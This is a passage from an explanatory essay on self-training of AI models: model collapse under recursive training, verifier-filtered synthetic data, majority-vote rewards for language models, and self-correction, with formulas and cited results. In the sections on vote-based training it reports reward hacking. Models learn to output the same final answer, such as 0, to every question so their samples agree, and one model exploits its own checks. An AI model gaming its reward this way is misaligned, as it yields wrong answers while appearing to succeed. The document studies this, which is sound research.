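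Retraining a model on its own output can also eliminate rare answers. Suppose each model gives every answer the frequency it had in the last sample, and one answer has a frequency of 0.1%. In a sample of 1,000, that answer has a 37% chance of not appearing, and then no later model can produce it. Population geneticists call this drift. It removes correct answers as readily as wrong ones, so it can't replace selection.

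Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 with a paper in *Nature*. They found that when generative models, including language models, were trained on their predecessors' output, they lost the rare parts of their data first.

### Decline that the usual scores miss

A model retrained on its own output can seem to improve at first. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text it had generated. Zhang tracked its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, and its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its predictions.

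| Round | Entropy | Perplexity | Entropy, 10% real text added | Perplexity, 10% real text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

For two rounds, perplexity improved while entropy fell by a quarter. A developer who looked only at perplexity would have kept retraining the model. Zhang's explanation is that perplexity depends mostly on common text, which the model still handles well while it gets worse at less common text.

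In five runs on a collection of simple children's stories, entropy fell by half before perplexity rose sharply, and the median gap was two rounds. The damage also became harder to undo in later rounds. Brief retraining on text that was 0.5% real lowered perplexity to 57 for the round 4 model, but only to 124 for the round 8 model. With 10% real text and four times as much training, both ended up below 39.

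Zhang then built a controller that limits the amount of synthetic text when entropy falls. It prevented collapse in all five runs, with a final perplexity of 11.9. But holding the synthetic share at 27% did slightly better, at 10.9. Zhang points out that nobody would have known to choose 27% without first running the controller. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the benefit came from the real text.

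Like perplexity, fluency can be a misleading score. *SynthSentry* (2026) mentions earlier findings that fluency and factual accuracy diverge in recursively trained language models.

### Keeping the original data

A simple precaution is to keep the original data and add each round's output to the pool. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, restate a result by Kazdan and colleagues for the Gaussian. If every round adds $n$ samples to the pool, the expected variance settles at a fraction

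$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

of the original. With $n$ = 100, that is 98.4%, and the mean ends up off by about 0.13 of the original standard deviation. The reason is that each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool. After $t$ rounds, the next batch can move the mean by only about $\sigma/(t\sqrt n)$, and the squares of these steps add up to a finite total.

Keeping the data limits new errors but doesn't correct existing ones. If the mean of the first 100 samples happened to be too high, that error stays in the pool, and adding more synthetic data won't reveal it.

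Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, are less optimistic about mixing. They study linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. They show that even one synthetic example per thousand can stop larger training sets from improving the model. In a simple version of their setting, the error never falls below about

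$$p^2 c^2,$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between synthetic and real answers.

This sets a minimum error but does not cause a runaway decline, and the minimum is very low when the synthetic share is small. The error from having too few examples is roughly $\sigma^2 d/n$ for $d$ parameters, $n$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, a synthetic share of 0.1% adds more error than this only beyond a million examples per parameter. A share of 10% does so beyond 100 examples per parameter.

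The result also assumes that the synthetic answers stay wrong by the same amount however much data there is. That assumption fits training on a large stock of text from an old model better than a loop in which each model replaces the last. Dohmatob and colleagues found that carefully mixing real and synthetic data over several rounds can reduce the damage, but only if the supply of real data grows at least as fast as the synthetic data. They also found that larger models generally degrade more when the synthetic data is poor, though very large ones may become more robust again.

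### Zenil's theorem

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, asks what happens if a system relies less and less on the outside world. Let $P$ be the true distribution of the data, $Q_t$ the distribution that model $t$ produces, and $\alpha_t$ the share of training signal that comes from outside. The next model learns from

$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t.$$

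The outside share can be fresh data, and Zenil also counts simulator results, environment feedback and verifier output, provided their correctness doesn't depend on the current model.

If $\alpha$ is constant and every model learns its training data perfectly, a fraction $(1-\alpha)^t$ of the original error remains after $t$ rounds, as in the Go example where a few search runs reached a finished game.

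Real training adds some random error $\xi_t$ each time. For the mean of the distribution, this gives

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mu_t + \alpha_t\,\mu_P + \xi_t.$$

With a constant $\alpha$, the pull towards the true mean $\mu_P$ eventually balances the new errors. The variance of the accumulated error levels off at about 10 times the variance from a single round if $\alpha$ is 5%, and about 50 times if it is 1%. As $\alpha_t$ goes to zero, the pull disappears and the model's mean drifts like a random walk. Zenil also argues that entropy falls until only a few outcomes remain if $\alpha$ is zero, each round uses a fixed number of samples, and the model is flexible enough to fit them closely. Training several models on each other's output may slow this decline but doesn't stop it.

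Zenil's target is the idea that AI could improve itself indefinitely with less and less human input. The theorem applies to one way of doing that, and several kinds of training loop don't meet its assumptions:

- **Loops with a lasting outside test.** Zenil excludes systems such as AlphaZero, in which fixed rules score every game, and other formally specified environments.
- **Loops whose random errors shrink.** In a pool that keeps all its data, the original share after 99 rounds is only 1% and still falling, yet the error stays bounded. The vanishing share causes unlimited drift only if each round adds as much new error as the last.
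- **Loops with amplification.** The theorem's models learn from samples of $Q_t$. In IDA they learn from the overseer's answers, which can be better than anything the model gives in one call.

Zenil thinks the exception for outside tests is narrow because language and most real-world questions have no perfect verifier, a learned verifier may degenerate like any other model, and a model can exploit a crude fixed test. These worries are reasonable, but they are not part of the proof, and a verifier doesn't have to be perfect to help.

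Zenil also uses the data-processing inequality to conclude that a closed loop can't become more intelligent, but the inequality limits how much information a model has about the world, not how well it uses that information.

### How good a filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how many mistakes a filter may let through. Take yes-or-no questions, and suppose a model labels a share $p$ of them wrongly. A filter keeps each correct label with probability $\phi$ and each wrong one with probability $\psi$. A new model trained on what is left can recover the right rule if correct labels outnumber wrong ones, which means $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, or

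$$p < p^* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

Without a filter, $p^*$ is 50%. If the filter keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, $p^*$ rises to 75%. With this filter, a model that is wrong 60% of the time could train a nearly perfect successor, because two thirds of the labels that pass are correct.

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the new model's accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at $p^*$. Their proof assumes the mistakes are random. If a model gets one type of question wrong nearly every time, most of the surviving labels for that type can still be wrong, even when the average looks good.

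Their experiments are less tidy but support the main idea. They trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. It was right to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was within 1% in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was right in only 19.2%, so the model's own probabilities couldn't pick out the good answers.

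The researchers then trained new models from scratch on the first model's answers. With 10 million unfiltered answers, 50 times the original amount of data, the new model did worse than the first. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model outperformed the first once $p^*$ reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a filter that keeps every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. The formula would have required a better filter, because the first model was wrong about 80% of the time. Wrong eigenvalues can differ from each other, which may make them easier to overcome than wrong yes-or-no labels.

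Feng and colleagues also had Llama-2, a language model from Meta, summarise news articles. They trained it on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human summaries, and it then summarised the whole collection. Three filters each chose some of these summaries for training the next model:

| Filter | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap with the human summaries | Better than the generator in every setting. The best 12.5% of summaries also beat training on all the human ones |
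| Llama-2's own probabilities | Better than the generator |
| Probabilities from Llama-3, a stronger summariser | About the same as choosing at random |

The stronger model, Llama-3, was therefore the worse selector. Feng and colleagues suggest that its judgments were less closely related to the strengths and weaknesses of Llama-2's text. In their theory, a filter's value depends on how its mistakes relate to the generator's as well as on its accuracy. They recommend estimating $p^*$ before training instead of assuming that the best available model will make the best filter.

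Llama-2's success with its own probabilities can be explained without self-correction. The model had learned from only an eighth of the articles, but the filter could choose from all of them, so the next model saw many new ones. The model's probabilities also favoured examples that were easy to learn from. In the eigenvalue task, where the model chose only among its own answers to a given question, its choices brought no improvement.

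### Where repeated filtering ends up

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a filtered loop over many rounds. The model is again a linear regression, with true parameters $\theta^*$. The verifier has its own estimate $\theta_c$, which may be wrong. It only accepts or rejects each synthetic example, and accepts those close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts.

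For a single parameter that starts with an error of about $1/n_0$ after training on $n_0$ real examples, the error after one filtered round is roughly

$$\frac{m}{n_1} + \frac{m^2}{n_0} + b^2.$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of accepted synthetic examples, $m$ is a number below 1 that measures how much the filter reduces random error, and $b$ is the bias the filter introduces. The formula omits a smaller term that is also zero when there is no bias. If $m$ is 0.5, $b$ is zero and the original model was trained on 100 real examples, the retrained model needs 67 accepted examples to match the original's error. With a very large number of accepted examples, the error falls to a quarter of the original's.

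A biased filter helps only if $b^2$ is less than $(1-m^2)/n_0$, so a model that started with more real examples needs a less biased filter. With $m$ = 0.5 and plenty of synthetic data, the bias can be up to 0.087 noise standard deviations for a model that started with 100 real examples, but only 0.0087 for one that started with 10,000.

Over many rounds the verifier's bias takes over. Yi and colleagues prove that there is a number $\rho$ below 1 such that, after $k$ rounds,

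$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{sampling error}.$$

If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the sampling error vanishes and the model converges to $\theta_c$, the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. A stricter filter makes the model converge faster, but to the same $\theta_c$.

Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 0.3, and each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model and the verifier. A model that starts at −1 reaches −0.13 after five rounds and 0.03, almost the true value, after seven. It then overshoots, reaching 0.16 after ten rounds and 0.29 after 20. A model that starts at +1 improves steadily and levels off at 0.3. Someone who doesn't know the true value can't tell from the loop itself when to stop.

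In an experiment with handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 real images. A separate network, trained on up to 60,000 real images, scored the generator's output, and the researchers kept the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality by FID, which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. After 40 rounds of retraining, the best generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without the filter, the images deteriorated badly. With filters trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The generator was in effect learning from the filter's 60,000 images through the filter's decisions about which outputs to keep.

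Unfiltered retraining isn't always so destructive. A small language model retrained on its own news summaries for 15 rounds stayed near its starting score. It always wrote the most probable next word, so it added no sampling noise. With a filter based on human summaries, its score rose for several rounds and then levelled off.

### A filter with a partial view

A verifier that is accurate on all the data it has seen can still harm the model. Qiao and colleagues consider organisations, such as hospitals, that can't share their records. Each organisation checks synthetic data against its own records, which cover only part of what the model should learn. In the theory, the filter keeps the samples closest to a target point $u^*$. The model's mean then moves to $u^*$ and its variance goes to zero, even if the training pool keeps all the original data.

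If a Gaussian's mean is already at the target and the filter keeps the quarter of samples closest to the centre, those samples have only 3.3% of the current curve's variance. Adding equal-sized batches of them to the pool reduces the pool's variance to about 10% of the original after ten rounds and 1.2% after a hundred. Without the filter, the pool would keep nearly all its variance. Each accepted sample is ordinary, so checking samples individually wouldn't reveal the loss of variance.

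Qiao and colleagues tested this with an image generator and ten parties, each holding a skewed collection of real images. In each round, a filter selected a quarter of the generated images. The table gives FID (lower is better) after ten rounds.

| How the images were chosen | CIFAR-10 (objects) | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Typical members of groups of generated images | 102 | 89 | 87 |
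| Closest to the average local image | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the variation in local images | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Best match to a single reference built from all ten collections | 85 | 69 | 75 |
| Combined scores from all ten parties, each based on its own collection | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On both sets of object images, the two filters that relied on one party's images did worse than random choice. They did better on faces, probably because faces are so alike that even a skewed collection represents them adequately. When the images were spread evenly among the parties instead, filtering beat random choice. So the harm came from using a narrow set of images as the reference, and both methods that drew on all ten collections largely repaired it without any party sharing its raw images.

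This experiment shows that a filter can make a degrading loop worse. It doesn't test the theory's claim that filtering can undo the protection the original images give, because the growing pool didn't include them.

### What limits a filter

Even a perfect verifier can only choose among the answers it receives. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a linear regression in which the verifier knows the true answers and accepts any within a distance $\delta$. The model adds random noise with standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ to its answers. If $\delta$ is small enough compared with $\tilde\sigma$, each round multiplies the remaining squared error by at most

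$$\frac{2}{9}\left(\frac{\delta}{\tilde\sigma}\right)^4,$$

down to a minimum that depends on how many answers the model generates. Where the formula applies, noise twice as large as $\delta$ cuts the error at least 72-fold in a round.

The noise helps because it sometimes turns the model's mistaken estimate into a correct answer, which the verifier keeps. If the noise is ten times smaller than $\delta$, even halving the error takes on the order of 100 rounds or more. The verifier then accepts mainly answers to questions the model already answers well, and training on them teaches it little. Selection in biology needs variation for the same reason, as did the shortest-path task.

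Too much noise or too strict a filter also causes problems, because few answers pass. Sheen and Zhou tested this on a model that scores how similar two sentences are, using human scores as the verifier. Moderate noise and a moderately strict filter gave the best results.

A filter can therefore correct errors that copying would preserve, including errors that every copy shares, if the model sometimes produces a better answer and the verifier can distinguish it from worse ones. The information needed to correct them comes from the verifier. An accept-or-reject decision that passes one answer in ten carries at most 0.47 bits, but millions of decisions can transfer a great deal, up to all the information the verifier contains.

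The overseer in IDA plays much the same role as $\theta_c$, but $\theta_c$ stays fixed, while amplification is supposed to improve the overseer each round. If it does, both the model and the point it moves toward get closer to the truth. If the model instead filters answers by its own current estimate, $\theta_c$ also moves, but only because the model does. Answers scattered evenly around that estimate are still centred on it after filtering, so the filter makes the model's answers more uniform but not more accurate.

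## Language models rewarded by their own votes and judgments

A model that filters answers by its own estimate may learn nothing, but a vote among its answers can still help. If the wrong answers to a maths problem are scattered, the most common answer can be right even when most attempts are wrong. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on such votes instead of an answer key.

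### Training with an answer key

STaR depends on an answer key to train a model on its own successful reasoning. It keeps only the reasoning that reaches the correct answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), when the model can't solve a problem, it can look at the correct answer and write reasoning that leads there, which becomes training data too. The key covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach it passes.

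Developers now mostly use reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program extracts the final answer from a response $y$ and compares it with the correct answer $a^*$:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{answer}(y) = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In GRPO, a common version, the model answers each question several times, and training makes responses more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below it. If right responses score 1, wrong ones score 0, and 4 of 16 are right, each right response is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the question has no effect. Training therefore selects among responses using an outside test. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) credits such training with much of the progress of DeepSeek-R1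 and Gemini 2.5, two leading models of 2025.

### Replacing the key with a vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, removed the answer key. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question, choosing its words partly at random.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
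3. The program gives 32 of the responses a reward of 1 if they match the label and 0 if they don't.
4. A GRPO update makes the rewarded responses more likely. The updated model casts the votes in the next round.

Rewarding a language model using its own votes is very similar to IDA. The vote combines many calls to the model into a better answer, and the update trains the model to give that answer in one call. The only selection comes from comparing the model's own answers with each other.

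The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
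| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 questions, rewarding it for answers that matched its own majority vote. It did almost as well as when they trained it on the same questions with the correct answers. Its single answers were also right more often than the majority vote of 64 samples from the original model.

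Some of this improvement may not reflect better mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smallest model's responses shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620, with a limit of 3,072, so some of its early failures may have been responses that rambled without reaching a usable answer. The gains were also smaller on harder problems, with accuracy rising from 22% to 39% at the hardest of five levels, compared with 26% to 71% at the easiest.

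On AIME 2024, the vote initially produced the right label for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. If the right answer is 7 and the vote picks 3, a response of 5 still correctly gets a reward of zero, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Wrong answers were so scattered that this happened most of the time. But whenever the label is wrong, every response that earns a reward is wrong too, so the update reinforces a mistake.

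### One question fixed and another entrenched

Suppose a model gets question A right in 60% of its samples and question B right in 40%, and its wrong samples on B all give the same answer. With 65 samples, the vote picks the more common answer about 95% of the time, which is the right answer to A and the wrong answer to B.

More samples make this worse on B. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with two possible answers, a vote among $m$ samples misses the model's more common answer with probability at most

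$$e^{-2m\gamma^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance between that answer's share and one half. Here $\gamma$ is 0.1, so with 1,000 samples the vote misses at most about twice in a billion tries. It is then almost certain to be right about A and wrong about B. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally identify the second kind of error without outside information, because a decisive wrong vote looks just like a decisive right one.

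In the usual form of this training, a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps each new model close to the last. He and colleagues show that an ideal update then changes the rewarded answer's probability from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

which multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose that factor is 1.5 and the vote always picks the more common answer. The model's accuracy then changes as follows:

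| Round | A, trained on votes | B, trained on votes | B, trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | 77% | 23% | 60% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | 84% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 97% |

When the model is trained on votes, its average accuracy on the two questions stays at 50% in every round, while it becomes almost certain of both answers. If the wrong answers to B had been scattered, the right answer would have won the vote with 40%, and training on votes would have led the model to answer both questions correctly.

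### What happens when training goes on

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same kind of reward on larger training sets and tested the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, rewarding agreement with the vote worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, and the model's score roughly doubled. With the third, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the vote-trained model's score peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on correct answers kept improving. The peak was about 75% of the other model's final score.

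As accuracy collapsed, agreement among the samples suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Giving one answer to everything earns the maximum reward because the samples all agree. In the example with questions A and B, training only strengthened answers the model already favoured, but here it produced an error that the original model didn't make.

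*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on science questions with majority-vote rewards, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer regardless of the question. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it still correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams, then answered 0. It got the full reward because the vote counted only final answers, and all the samples agreed.

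He and colleagues looked for training settings that would prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that need no answer key and varied the settings for each. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The model failed differently under different rewards:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers the total.
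- Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Majority votes, and a measure of confidence called self-certainty, led to a slower decline.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming when it tested four confidence-based rewards on the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Training helped at first, but longer training risked reinforcing incorrect programs.

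In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 training problems but consistent reward hacking with 512 or more. They suspect that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. Varying the questions also helps. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), three Qwen models declined sharply under plain majority voting, while a method that also used votes on rephrased questions kept its labels accurate. Rephrasing works a little like von Neumann's scrambler, since an error that depends on the wording may not appear in both votes.

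Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop. This works, but checking against known answers brings back an outside test.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) offers a general account of why self-training works at all. It defines *sharpening* as any process that shifts a model towards responses it already scores highly. The score, $r_{\text{self}}$, can be the probability the model gives to the whole response. A fully sharpened model would always answer a question $x$ with

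$$\arg\max_y\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x).$$

A model may score a good response above all others and still rarely write it, because it writes one word at a time and the number of possible responses is enormous. Finding the best one takes a search, and training can store the results of many searches in the model's parameters. The paper calls what the model gains this way "hidden knowledge". As with the card shuffles, the model needs no new facts to gain it.

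Sharpening treats an error the same way if the model scores it highly. He and colleagues prove that if the leading answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, its probability goes to 1 and every other answer's goes to 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result. On question B, training would eventually remove a right answer that the model used to give 40% of the time, and later votes could not recover it.

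He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding the model for confidence in its own answers. On 22 problems, it became surer of its first answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

A popular wrong answer can still lose if something other than popularity affects the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a wrong answer can gain votes round after round, and that checking answers with an outside tool can correct it.

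### Wrong votes that cancel out

Sharpening describes what happens on each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give the strongest evidence so far that this sharing can correct errors without outside labels. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same mathematics questions in two separate runs, one using correct answers and the other using majority votes, with 256 questions per step and 16 responses per question.

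On the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which were held out from training, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as drawing new samples would have corrected by chance. Training that only sharpened the model toward its original majority answers would have corrected none of them. Of the majority answers that had been right, only 4.4% became wrong.

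To explain this, Wilson and colleagues measured how each response would change the model's parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own responses account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm to its own question, and matters only if many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction. If the updates from $B$ questions partly share a direction, the useful part of the total update grows in proportion to $B$. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with $\sqrt B$. In a large enough batch, quadrupling the number of questions roughly halves the errors' relative size, however common they are.

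They tested this by corrupting correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table compares the direction of each update with the direction that fully correct rewards would give, after correcting for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and a negative value means partly opposite. (Estimates can slightly exceed 1.)

| Rewards | Share wrong | Direction |
|---|---|---|
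| Flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flipped at random | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flipped by a rule about response length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flipped by a rule about response length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

As in the arithmetic experiments, the pattern of the errors mattered more than their number. For all five models tested, the majority vote pointed in the correct direction, within measurement error.

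The correction came mainly from votes on other questions in the batch. On 76 training questions where the majority was wrong, an update based on votes still made the right answer more likely 82% of the time, because those other votes outweighed the wrong label. The votes draw on what the model learned in its original training, much of it from human writing. The researchers also contributed by choosing questions with a single, easily extracted answer. Since Qwen models sometimes improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, some of the gain may not depend on the labels.

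The model still improved more when trained on correct answers. After 20 steps, its accuracy on all of MATH-500 with a 64-sample vote had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on votes, and to 84.5% with training on correct answers. The runs were short, and errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where a mistake recurs across many questions, as with a common misconception.

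### Judging answers and producing them

A model can teach itself only if its judgments choose better answers than it usually gives. The generation-verification gap measures this. Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$, let $w(x,y)$ be the weight its own judgment puts on that answer, and let $u(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. Reweighting the model's answers by its judgments gives a new distribution $f_w$, proportional to $f \cdot w$, and the gap is

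$$\mathrm{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f_w}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f}[u].$$

If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, and accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and $b$ of its wrong ones, this becomes

$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

The gap is positive only if the model is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. *S²R* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when it checked answers by solving the problem again, recognised 87% of right answers as right and 67% of wrong ones as wrong, so $a$ is 0.87 and $b$ is 0.33. If half its answers were right, 72.5% of those it accepted would be right, a gap of 22.5 points. If 95% were right, the same $a$ and $b$ would give a gap of only 3 points. For a vote that always picks the more common answer, the gap is +40 points on question A and −40 on question B.

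*Mind the Gap* (2024) found that the gap depends on model size. The smallest models it tested, including two with 0.5 billion parameters, got some answers right but showed no positive gap with nearly every way of checking. When medium and large models reasoned before judging, the gap was always positive. With some ways of checking, a relative version of the gap grew roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used to pretrain the model.

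The task matters at least as much. According to *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, recognising errors was easier than avoiding them only where checking was exceptionally easy. One such task is Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The right combination is hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic.

He and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B judge its own Countdown solutions and trained it on those judgments. Its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. At around step 200, the base version of the model began to exploit its own checks, but the rewards became more accurate again as training continued. He and colleagues count this as an outside reward because arithmetic determines the right verdict. But the model did the checking, so this is still an internal comparison, and it worked fairly well.

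Self-training tends to shrink the majority vote's lead over a single answer, which is what the model learns from. In the 20 steps that Wilson and colleagues ran with majority rewards, single answers improved by 23.7 percentage points and 64-sample votes by 2.6, so the lead shrank by about 21 points. Repeated checking without training runs into a related problem. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became steadily worse at recognising right answers among those still under revision. This is partly to be expected, because any right answers still under revision are ones the model has already rejected.

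### Errors fixed and errors introduced

When a model revises its answers, it can also spoil good ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates the two effects. Let $p_0$ be accuracy before revision and $p_1$ accuracy after it, $c$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $\gamma$ the share of right answers it spoils. Then

$$p_1 - p_0 = (1-p_0)\,c - p_0\,\gamma,$$

so revision helps only if

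$$\frac{c}{\gamma} > \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

To improve, a model that is right 75% of the time has to correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. At 95% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 19.

Reitich applies this to an earlier test of GPT-4 on 200 school-level word problems. GPT-4 got 191 right at first and 183 after revising its answers. Since only nine answers were wrong at first, revision must have made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong. In another version of the test, an answer key was used so that only wrong answers were revised, and the score rose to 195 because GPT-4 fixed four of its nine mistakes.

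*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) derives the same condition and tests seven models on three sets of questions. Revision lowered accuracy unless a model changed fewer than about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while the other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

The 0.5% boundary probably wouldn't hold everywhere. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and fixes 10% of its errors breaks even if it changes 0.53% of its right answers to wrong ones. If it started at 70% accuracy and fixed the same share of its errors, it would break even at 4.3%. But the measured boundary shows that an accurate model can get only a small share of its right answers wrong before its overall accuracy falls.

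One remedy is to have the model check an answer before deciding whether to change it. For GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones from 2% to zero, and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Liu and Meng think that such prompts can prevent this damage, but that fixing many more errors probably requires training.

If $c$ and $\gamma$ stay the same over many rounds, accuracy after round $t$ is

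$$p_t = p^* + (1-c-\gamma)^t\,(p_0-p^*), \qquad p^* = \frac{c}{c+\gamma}.$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues give a formula of the same form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. With $c$ = 10% and $\gamma$ = 2%, accuracy approaches 83%. After five rounds, a model that starts at 70% reaches 76%, but one that starts at 95% falls to 89%.

The errors that remain in better models may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's, which more often set up the problem wrongly. Over three rounds of self-correction, GPT-3.5 fixed 68% of its errors, while DeepSeek stayed at about 20%.

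Seeing another model's solutions can make a model more accurate or less. On 500 arithmetic problems, Reitich showed Mistral's worked solutions to Llama 3.2, the better model at this task. Llama corrected 32 of its own wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral was shown Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 answers and got 10 newly wrong, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

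In IDA, the spoiled answers would become training targets along with the fixed ones. If the loop works, $p_0$ also rises each round, so a revision step that helps a weak model can start to harm its successors. With $c$ at 10% and $\gamma$ at 2%, that happens once accuracy passes 83%. To keep improving, later models would have to fix a larger share of their errors or spoil a smaller share of their right answers.

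## Students that lose or inherit their teachers' errors

A model trained on an overseer's answers doesn't have to reproduce the right and wrong ones in the same proportion. Distillation can remove some errors without filtering or comparing answers. It can also pass on traits that nobody can find in the training data.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

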